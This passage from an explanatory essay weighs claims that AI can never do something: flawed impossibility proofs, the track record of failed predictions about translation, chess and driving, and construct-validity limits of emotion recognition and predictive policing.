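*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the reduction feeds it samples from any distribution that a computer can generate quickly. If a method learned human behaviour well but failed on those other samples, there would be no contradiction. The appendix to the paper containing the proof, however, requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof works, but it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists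 have known since the 1980s.

To show that something in the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof is otherwise unchanged, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

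Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues consider it significant that their proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly, but Guerzhoy replied that this restriction still allows data with no human-like structure. A cryptographic hash function, for example, which scrambles its input irreversibly, is quick to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples.

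He also rejected their claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They had made Dr. Ingenia's work easier in several ways, such as giving her perfect data, but requiring her method to cope with arbitrary distributions may have made it harder. A successful repair would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for the built-in tendencies that a learning method can have that suit its subject, as some neural networks suit images.

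Guerzhoy's objection is enough to stop the theorem from supporting a categorical claim, although, as he acknowledged, it does not prove that human-like AI is learnable. The theorem's low standard is another reason for doubt, because language models already produce human-like replies far more often than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but it then does not specify the level of complexity at which machines must fail.

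*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, also published Guerzhoy's criticism of it in 2026. His *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) restated the criticism and added that arguments of this type depend on unproven assumptions in computer science, above all that P ≠ NP, which most experts believe. Roughly, P ≠ NP means that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

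Guerzhoy also asked whether such arguments apply to people. Physical processes on Earth produced humans, so anyone who thinks that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language must explain how humans came to have it. This is a good reply to claims about all physical processes. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because the theorem concerns learning from records of behaviour, and evolution did not produce people that way.

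### Von Neumann's proof

A gap of this kind can last for decades, even in the work of a great mathematician. In a 1932 book, John von Neumann argued that no theory of hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics often gives only probabilities, such as a 50 per cent chance that an electron's spin will be measured as "up". A hidden variable would be a further fact about the electron that determines the result in advance.

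Von Neumann assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages. This is always true in quantum mechanics, even for quantities that no experiment can measure together. He also required it of the hypothetical hidden states. Every quantity has a definite value in such a state, so its average is that value, and the values would have to add up.

Electron spin shows why no hidden state can meet von Neumann's requirement. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. In quantum mechanics, the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions equals √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so its value must be +√2 or −√2. But the requirement would make that value the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, which can only be 2, 0 or −2.

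The mathematics is valid, but nothing justifies the requirement. Measuring spin along the diagonal takes a different arrangement of the apparatus, so the result need not be the sum of the results of two measurements that nobody made. Only the averages over many electrons have to add up, and a hidden-variable theory can ensure that they do. The physicist John Bell made this criticism in 1966, but the philosopher Grete Hermann had already published it in 1935, as Mermin and Rüdiger Schack note in *Homer nodded* (2018).

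According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), scientists almost completely ignored Hermann for nearly 30 years and kept citing the proof, although it ruled out only a very limited class of hidden variables. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a counterexample, a hidden-variable theory that gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

Historians and physicists still disagree about what von Neumann meant. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misread him, and Dennis Dieks developed this defence in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). They say von Neumann claimed only that hidden variables could not fit within the existing mathematical structure of quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack side with Hermann and Bell. If Bub and Dieks are right, von Neumann did not make the mistake, but other hidden-variable theories remain possible, so the people who cited him as ruling out all of them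 were still wrong.

Bell later proved a theorem that avoids the faulty assumption, but it excludes hidden variables only if distant events cannot influence each other instantly. Someone may likewise find a sound theorem about learning human behaviour, but its conclusion would probably be narrower than the one van Rooij and colleagues drew.

Readers who cannot follow a proof can still quickly test a claim based on it by checking whether the consequences people draw from the theorem would rule out something that already exists. The cases of Bohm's theory and ImageNet suggest this test.

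### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) overstates what is impossible. It concludes that automated safety verification and recursive self-improvement are both impossible, and that there are "no computational escape routes" for any computational approach to AI safety. But a computer can verify a neural network with an 8-bit input by trying all 256 possibilities. A theorem about universal approximators also does not automatically apply to the network a developer releases. The term describes a whole family of networks, which between them can imitate practically any function, while the released network has a fixed size and computes one function.

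*The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a theorem that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy picked at random would therefore almost certainly be unsafe. But fractions also have measure zero among the numbers between 0 and 1, and they are easy to find: ½ is one. Engineers do not pick policies at random, so the theorem alone does not show that they will fail to find a safe one.

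The paper deals separately with systems that may make some errors, which is the more important case for policy. Brcic and Yampolskiy think that complete guarantees of safety are unattainable but probabilistic ones are possible, and they ask how strong a guarantee would be enough. That depends on the harm a failure could cause. One failure in a million decisions would be excellent for a spam filter but intolerable for a system that could start a nuclear war. A theorem that rules out only perfect safety can therefore support a ban if even a tiny risk is unacceptable. But that is a judgment about values, and anyone who makes it would have to explain why they accept similar risks from humans.

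*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) invokes a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. He proved that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether some finite structure makes it true. The theorem covers finite structures of any size, so it does not defeat the objection that real computers are finite. If the size is limited, a computer can in principle check every structure up to that limit, although this may take far too long. For a particular machine, the obstacle is again time and computing resources, and a proof about unlimited sizes does not establish how much of either is needed.

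Pérez-Acle points out that no general procedure can certify that a program obeys a rule never to do something, but that rule writers can instead require a visible step, such as publishing a signed record before the program acts. An inspector can confirm that this step was taken, and nothing the program does later can undo it. Such a rule is easier to enforce, but it prevents harm only if the step makes the harm less likely.

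## Checking a claim against the record of earlier ones

Most people who say that AI will never do something have no theorem to support the claim, but readers can still check how similar claims have turned out. Since the 1950s, scholars have been naming things that computers will never do, and opponents of a ban can point to several who were wrong. But popular lists of these mistakes are unreliable. Some of the best-known statements did not originally contain a "never", and others were not about performance.

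### Translation

The Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel took up machine translation in 1951 and organised a conference on it a year later. Bar-Hillel (1953) thought that fully automatic, highly accurate translation "seems out of the question in the near future". He added that success would take storage for trillions of bits of information, programs that could improve greatly by learning, or some mixture of the two.

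By 1960 Bar-Hillel had stopped attaching conditions to his claim. His paper *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) discusses a story in which little John finds his toy box. Any reader of the sentence "The box was in the pen" knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel first wrote that he knew of no program that could work this out, but a paragraph later he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could. He argued that a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. He granted that a machine might make such inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person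 would.

The same text contains a milder claim, that good automatic translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future". The explicit "never" came two years later, when Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* that the quality of automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

That claim has failed, after about sixty years. Current language models translate technical prose about as well as professionals do, and they handle the playpen example easily. It is hard to say exactly when the claim failed because Bar-Hillel set no test for "approach", although he did explain that he was comparing machines with an average human translator, not with perfection. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues still said only that computers could translate most passages "to at least an understandable level".

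Bar-Hillel's conditional statement of 1953 has lasted much better. It correctly described what a solution would need, though he wrongly concluded that nobody would ever build one. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 trillion bits of storage and acquires its abilities by learning. Statistical learning eventually worked, but his *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) devoted a section to criticising the "overestimation of statistics", and in 1962 he called speculation about learning machines for translation "premature" at best.

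Time magazine's *Translation Trouble* attributed another "never" to Bar-Hillel, reporting that he had given up all hope of a machine that could acceptably translate a real work of literature. It is hard to judge whether this prediction was right, since critics disagree about which human translations of a novel are acceptable. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1962 that he was not qualified to discuss literary translation.

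### Chess and the programs of the 1960s

In 1960 Mortimer Taube, an American pioneer of computerised indexing, wrote of machines, "They cannot play chess any more than they can play football." He thought that playing a game, in the ordinary sense of the word, includes such things as seeing that the line between two pieces is empty, which a machine can only calculate. He was not predicting that machines would choose bad moves, so a machine's victory over a grandmaster could not refute him. A better objection is that blind people play chess without seeing the board.

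In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found the claims about performance in Taube's 1961 book unpersuasive. Taube argued that translation needs an intuition that computers cannot have. He also seemed to argue that machine learning is impossible, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play draughts.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the most substantial early critique of AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that a program by Simon and two colleagues had since lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

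Dreyfus's explanation was that the number of possible continuations in chess grows exponentially, so a machine cannot examine them all and needs rules for deciding which to ignore. Good human players do not seem to use such rules. They notice that part of the board looks weak or promising, and only then count out moves. Dreyfus doubted that a programmer could express this ability as rules. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of those facts depend on which pieces are in danger. A complete definition of "danger" would therefore send the machine into a loop, and a simpler one would make it play crudely.

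Dreyfus wrote that activities like chess were open to digital computers "to only a small extent", not that a computer would never play good chess. He called translating natural language and recognising varied patterns "totally intractable" for them. He also wrote that the boundary of what existing computers could do was "near", and that real progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

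Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching an enormous number of positions. Simon's prediction was off by thirty years. Dreyfus was right that progress would be slow, but he underestimated how far search could go.

Dreyfus deserves more credit for his claims about language and pattern recognition. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the critique poor, concluded after reading it that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s "for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues agree, but fault him for pushing his predictions to extremes. Programs built from handwritten rules never handled ordinary language adequately. The systems that succeeded learn from examples, and they run on digital computers. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer"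 when he meant one programmed in the style of the day. His claim is true if read that way but false as he wrote it, and a government that had relied on it to ban work on digital pattern recognition would have banned the approach that later succeeded.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar point more carefully in 1961. In a passage that Dreyfus quoted, he suggested that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", one in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. Neural networks fit that description reasonably well, although engineers simulate them on ordinary chips.

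The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert replied angrily to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing him of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to believe that "no algorithm can achieve the desired purpose". Bar-Hillel had reasoned the same way when he went from "I know of no program" to "no imaginable program".

### Understanding, driving and a moved table

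John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, puts no limit on what AI can do, so it should not be counted as a failed prediction. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he could not read. By following them, he would give the same answers as a program that passed for a Chinese speaker, but no one in the room would understand Chinese. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, Searle allowed that the program could do everything a human being does. Advances in what AI can do have therefore not refuted his argument, and further advances could not refute it either.

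In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers would take over. One of their examples of a hard task was turning left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that it was "hard to imagine" discovering the set of rules that could replicate what a driver does. This is again an argument from imagination, but they described the difficulty as a present one. Retellings tended to drop that qualification. MIT News reported in 2005 that Levy was asking how to prepare people for non-routine work, "the kind that computers cannot do". Levy and Murnane's own later summary, *How Computers Are Transforming American Jobs*, has the more careful "still cannot".

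Google announced in 2010 that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2011), in *Race Against the Machine*, compared this announcement with the earlier book to show how far the technology had exceeded careful expectations. Those cars had people behind the wheel, ready to take over. A firmer refutation came in 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

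Frank Levy and Richard Murnane were right that the rules of a left turn were too hard to write out, but engineers turned out not to need them. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson, who worked on Google's cars, identifies the key advances as machine learning, large-scale mapping, and better laser and radar sensors. The sociologist Karen Levy (2021) concluded more generally that it now matters less whether a task is clearly definable and repeatable.

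Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more recent claim of this kind in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text anywhere explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000". OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered such questions correctly. A correct answer about a table does not refute LeCun's broader thesis that text alone teaches a machine too little about the physical world.

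| Claim | Date | State in December 2026 | Time to refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot play chess, in the full sense of "play" | 1960 | Performance cannot refute it | None |
| Automatic translation will never approach human quality | 1962 | Refuted for technical prose | About 60 years |
| Digital computers can do little in games like chess | 1965 | Refuted | 32 years |
| Digital computers cannot recognise varied patterns | 1965 | Refuted, though true of the programs of the day | About 50 years |
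| Running a program never amounts to understanding | 1980 | Performance cannot refute it | None |
| The rules of a left turn are hard to imagine finding | 2004 | True of handwritten rules, but cars now drive without them | 16 years |
| A model trained on text will never learn that the object moves with the table | 2022 | Refuted | About 14 months |

The times in the last column get shorter, but the table cannot show that claims of "never" now typically fail within a year or two. A table drawn up in 2026 can list a claim from 2022 as refuted only if it failed within four years, whereas a claim from 1962 has had more than sixty years to fail. Many claims made since 2020 may take decades to fail, or may never fail.

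### Predictions that came too early

Optimists have a poor record as well. Dreyfus collected some of their mistakes. In 1957 Edwin Reifler, a translation researcher, promised that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Bar-Hillel preferred estimates of five years, which were also too short. Another failed prediction came from Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he thought hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

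Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked at forecasts of human-level AI more systematically, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Experts had made 62 of them, and 34 per cent of the experts' predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. So did 39 per cent of those by journalists, writers and other amateurs. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern.

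The experts also disagreed with one another about as much as the amateurs did. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise has no visible benefit on this question, which they attributed mainly to lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

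Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from such patterns. In a collection that grew out of the same search, 46 of 65 individual forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The fifteen failures are also a lopsided sample. All of them predicted human-level AI too early, because a forecast can prove too late only after human-level AI has arrived.

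Surveys avoid some of this bias, because the surveyor chooses whom to ask. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. The first group was plainly wrong by 1992, and on most definitions the second was wrong by 2022.

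Researchers have also erred in the other direction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The median respondent expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, but it took fewer than ten. The same respondents were too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop assistant in less than six years, but in 2022 no robot could.

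### Why nobody can keep a fair score

Unless a proof or a law of nature supports it, a claim that AI can never do something stays open until a working machine refutes it, so a tally of settled cases will consist entirely of failed claims. By contrast, a sceptic who says only "not yet" is right every year until the machine appears. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Dreyfus a "baseline predictor", someone who always gives the same answer and from whom there is nothing to learn. Another comment in the same thread gave Dreyfus some credit for getting the reasons right. A sceptic's reasons are more useful than their track record, because readers can check the reasons before the machine exists.

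Failed predictions also make better stories than successful ones, and people embellish them. This has happened to optimists as much as to Taube. Critics of AI often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article contains enough other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make his denial plausible.

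Both sides also change the standard. When Bar-Hillel attacked fully automatic translation of high quality, Masterman (1959) defended fully automatic translation that was "reasonably idiomatic", a lower target. In the 1950s and 1960s, some AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else, so people stopped regarding chess as a test of intelligence. That change was reasonable, since they had learned something about chess, but it means that "intelligence" refers to different things in a claim from 1960 and one from 2000. Dreyfus later said that he had never called achievements in AI impossible. Armstrong and colleagues advise ignoring such reinterpretations and scoring only what the author wrote at the time.

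The result also depends on who judges the predictions. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them. Of the ratings, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest could not be classified. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned himself found that 102 of 108 predictions were correct.

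An invented example shows how much selective memory could distort the count. Suppose a historian finds 20 recorded claims that machines would never do something, and events have refuted 14 of them. The raw share is 70 per cent. Now suppose that a refuted claim is three times as likely to get into the record as one that still stands, because people enjoy repeating it. To correct for this, the historian divides the refuted claims by three:

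corrected share = (14 ÷ 3) / (14 ÷ 3 + 6) ≈ 4.7 / 10.7 ≈ 44 per cent.

If refuted claims were ten times as likely to be recorded, the share would be 19 per cent. Nobody has measured the real ratio.

This correction covers only claims that have failed so far. Some of the six that haven't failed may be too recent to have been proved wrong. If three of them fail later, the share that is eventually wrong becomes (4.7 + 3) / 10.7, or about 72 per cent, slightly more than the raw figure. The record looks worse for "never" than it is because people remember failed claims more readily, but it also looks better because recent claims are counted as correct too soon. Without knowing the size of either effect, any exact percentage is unreliable, even one from a well-researched list.

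### Evidence from 2026

The set of tests that machines do badly on now changes quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. People could solve all of them, and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard test setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent with the standard setup.

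Anyone who concluded in March that this kind of model could not master unfamiliar environments was proved wrong within eight months. The difference between Astra's two scores also shows that the software around a model can determine whether it passes, so a claim about what "the model" can never do may actually be about how someone connected it to the test.

Mathematics has supplied firmer evidence, because a proof is either correct or not. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only sustained work from progress that needs a new insight, which is much harder to forecast. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They thought nobody could sensibly say when it would be solved, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026.

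In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Lovelace was right that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, but that limit does not apply to computers in general.

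Other evidence from that November favours the sceptics. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google's Kelly and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

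The exam's questions were chosen from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the results show weak spots, not how often models fail in everyday use. They still matter for claims about reliability. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, has only about an 86 per cent chance of completing five tries without a mistake and about a 5 per cent chance of completing a hundred. The claim "AI will never read this kind of image" is different from "AI will never read it reliably enough to be trusted ten thousand times in a row", and the record of the first kind of claim is little evidence about the second.

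Bar-Hillel made a version of this point in 1960. He warned that the last 20 per cent of a problem takes many times the effort of the first 80, and added that a few per cent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". The warning about effort has held up well, but his argument did not establish that those last few per cent could never be solved.

### What confidence the record allows

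A claim that AI will never perform some task deserves little confidence if no theorem or physical law supports it. The reason is how earlier claims were argued, not how many failed. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and Levy and Murnane all understood the methods of their time well, but each inferred the difficulty of the task itself from the failure of those methods. Each time, somebody solved the problem by a route the sceptic had dismissed or not considered. A new claim that relies on the same inference gives a reader no reason to expect it to fare better, and its author's standing adds little. Armstrong and colleagues observe that the leading experts of the 1950s and 1960s were wildly optimistic, while Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in computing, was often right.

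The same history gives more support to claims limited to a method or a period. "Not with handwritten rules" was correct about translation, vision and driving. "Not for several decades" would have been correct about translation in 1960, and a policy based on it would have been well informed for most of a working lifetime. It is less clear how long a period such a claim can safely cover today. "Not for ten years" was cautious in 1960, but the 2016 Putnam forecast was wrong by about 25 years.

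A sceptic can earn more confidence by naming what success would require, as Bar-Hillel did in 1953. If a sceptic says, for example, that no machine will judge proportionality until it can follow the intentions of strangers in an unfamiliar place, engineers can test that ability separately, and the results will strengthen or weaken the forecast.

None of this shows that machines will succeed at a particular task or by a particular date. Laundry, for example, was expected to be easy for machines but turned out to be hard. Someone who answers "AI will never do this" with "people always say that, and they are always wrong" is also making a categorical claim, and is relying on a record that leaves out most of the claims that haven't been disproved.

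## Checking whether the task can be done by anyone: emotion recognition and crime prediction

Bar-Hillel made predictions about translation, and Levy and Murnane about driving. People could already do both, so a machine that did them was at least conceivable. Campaigners against emotion recognition and crime prediction often make a stronger claim. They argue that what developers want to detect does not exist, or leaves no reliable trace in the data, so no person or machine could detect it. If they are right, the long list of refuted predictions is not evidence against their claim, because there is no better method for engineers to find.

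Their claim is about construct validity, which is whether the thing a test or system is supposed to measure exists and whether the test or system measures it. Phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, lacked construct validity. Two phrenologists might agree on the size of a bump to the millimetre, but the bump had nothing to do with the person's honesty, so measuring it more precisely would not have helped.

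### Tasks that no system could do

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which people reported harm from the failure of an AI or data-driven product. Most of its categories of failure describe fixable faults, such as corrupt data or a missing safety feature. One category, impossible tasks, covers cases in which "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work".

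"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls a task conceptually impossible if there is no plausible connection between the data and the thing to be predicted. Its main example is inferring "criminality" from a face, which researchers at Harrisburg University said in 2020 that they could do without racial bias. Whether someone is a criminal depends on what the law forbids and whom the courts convict, and a change in the law doesn't change anyone's face. A program might still sort photographs of convicts from other photographs better than chance without detecting criminality, for instance because police stations have harsher lighting.

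They call a task practically impossible if the target is real but developers lack the data to measure it. They put many predictive policing tools in this group because accurate records of when and where crimes occur do not exist and, they write, never will. They also note that a task can be impossible for one set of developers and possible for another. American hospital records, for example, are so fragmented and so geared to billing that several medical uses of AI fail there. Developers in a country with better records might succeed. Since this kind of impossibility often depends on the available data, it supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

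The term "impossible task" is already used more loosely. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the categories of Raji and colleagues but describes impossible tasks as those beyond a system's capability, which would include anything a particular system cannot do yet.

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the term "Impossible AI" for products such as predictive policing and software that infers emotion, personality, gender or sexuality. Sharma takes these examples from earlier critics without arguing for each one, and acknowledges that impossibility is hard to prove. Many researchers and companies see the scientific problems with emotion recognition as "a hurdle, not a wall". Raji and colleagues also concede that some of these critiques rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds. Calling a product impossible is therefore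 not evidence against it, and a reader has to look at the science of the particular task.

### What a face reveals about a feeling

Much emotion recognition software relies on basic emotion theory, which traditionally holds that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere make and recognise. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

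Barrett and her colleagues reviewed studies of the faces people make separately from studies of what observers see in a face. They examined how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people often feel these emotions without making those faces, and they make the same faces for other reasons.

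A link of this kind may be real and still be of little use to an employer. Suppose 10 of 100 employees are angry. Four of the angry ones scowl, and so do nine of the other 90, who are concentrating or have a headache. Software that reports anger whenever it detects a scowl is right about 4 people out of 13, or about 31 per cent. That is about three times as accurate as picking employees at random, so a researcher could truthfully report a connection between scowling and anger. But the software would wrongly label nine people as angry and miss six of the ten who were.

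Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* used photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Another group's ratings of the photographs changed when the scenarios were included. Actors may not feel what they portray, so this is evidence about how people show emotions, and only indirectly about how they feel them.

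*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* tested the other half of the theory, that people everywhere recognise the same expressions. Its two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania found little evidence for this. The results fit the view that people learn from their culture how to interpret faces.

Defenders of basic emotion theory replied that the review had criticized too simple a version of the theory. In a commentary published with the review, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues argued that there are dozens of distinguishable emotions, not six, and that people express them with the voice and body as well as the face. Their examples, according to the Association for Psychological Science, include embarrassed smiles and sympathetic sounds. If they are right, a test of six stereotyped faces shows little about how much information faces contain.

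Defenders of emotion recognition can cite large-scale evidence. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to short films, and compared their facial expressions with their reports of what they felt. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that faces reveal nothing about feelings. But a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos may be too weak to show what one employee is feeling at a given moment.

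Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the scientific conclusions as still debated and add that people express emotion with their whole bodies, in context, and that "not everything is in the face". The evidence therefore supports fairly well the limited claim that nobody can reliably tell what an individual feels from the face alone, but it does not support the claim that AI can never recognise emotions. People combine faces with words, tone of voice and knowledge of the situation, and often recognise emotions correctly. A machine could use the same information.

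### Feelings and labels

Developers' published accuracy figures often measure performance on a different task. Developers commonly train emotion recognition software on photographs that people have labelled "angry", "sad" and so on. If the software then scores 95 per cent on new photographs, it has correctly predicted the label people gave 95 per cent of them, but those people may be wrong about what the person in the photograph felt.

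In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, which viewers tend to misread when they see only her face. Williams had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open and was triumphant. Software trained on these viewers' labels would make the same mistake, and a test that used those labels would mark its answer as correct.

A model that agrees with labellers more often than its predecessor is better at predicting labels. To find out whether it is also better at detecting feelings, researchers would have to compare its answers with other evidence of what people felt, usually their own reports. Those reports are imperfect, and employees have a reason to lie when a manager wants to know if they are bored. It may therefore be impossible to check the software's accuracy in the places where employers most want to use it.

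Predicting labels can still be useful. A blind person may want to know how a colleague's face would look to others, and a trainee actor may want to know whether an audience would see grief. Both want the label itself, so the objection about construct validity largely disappears. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) make a related distinction between noting that someone is smiling and concluding that the person is happy, and count only the second as emotion recognition.

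### Predictions about crime

Unlike a feeling, a crime leaves evidence that other people can check. Anyone who predicts that a prisoner will commit a violent offence within two years can later check the court records, but there is no comparable record of whether an employee was secretly angry. The Commission's guidelines cite a Dutch validation study of OxRec, a tool for estimating the risk of violent reoffending.

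But court and police records show whom the authorities caught, which is not the same as who committed a crime. Suppose two districts have 100 residents each, and ten people in each will commit a burglary next year. The police patrol the first district more heavily, so they arrest six of its burglars but only three in the second. A tool that gives residents of the first district a 6 per cent risk and residents of the second a 3 per cent risk matches the arrest record. But it rates the first district as twice as risky when both have the same number of burglars, and another year of similar arrests would seem to confirm the error. If the police then moved more patrols to the first district, the gap in arrests would grow.

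This problem is why Raji and colleagues think the necessary data will never exist. Their claim is too broad to apply equally to every crime. Police learn of most murders but far fewer thefts, and victim surveys reveal some unreported crimes. How misleading the records are depends on the offence and the place, so a tool for one offence may be much less misleading than a tool for another.

Some opponents of predictive policing ask for proof that it works instead of claiming that it never can. Sharma reports that in early 2024 a group of Democratic members of Congress asked the US Justice Department to stop funding it unless someone proved that it met standards of accuracy and did not discriminate. Other critics want a permanent end to predictive policing, not a conditional moratorium, and the Californian cities of Oakland and Santa Cruz have banned it.

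### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has prohibited certain practices since February 2025. One is the sale or use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education. The prohibition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, so it does not apply to software that infers the mood of an email from its words. The Act allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

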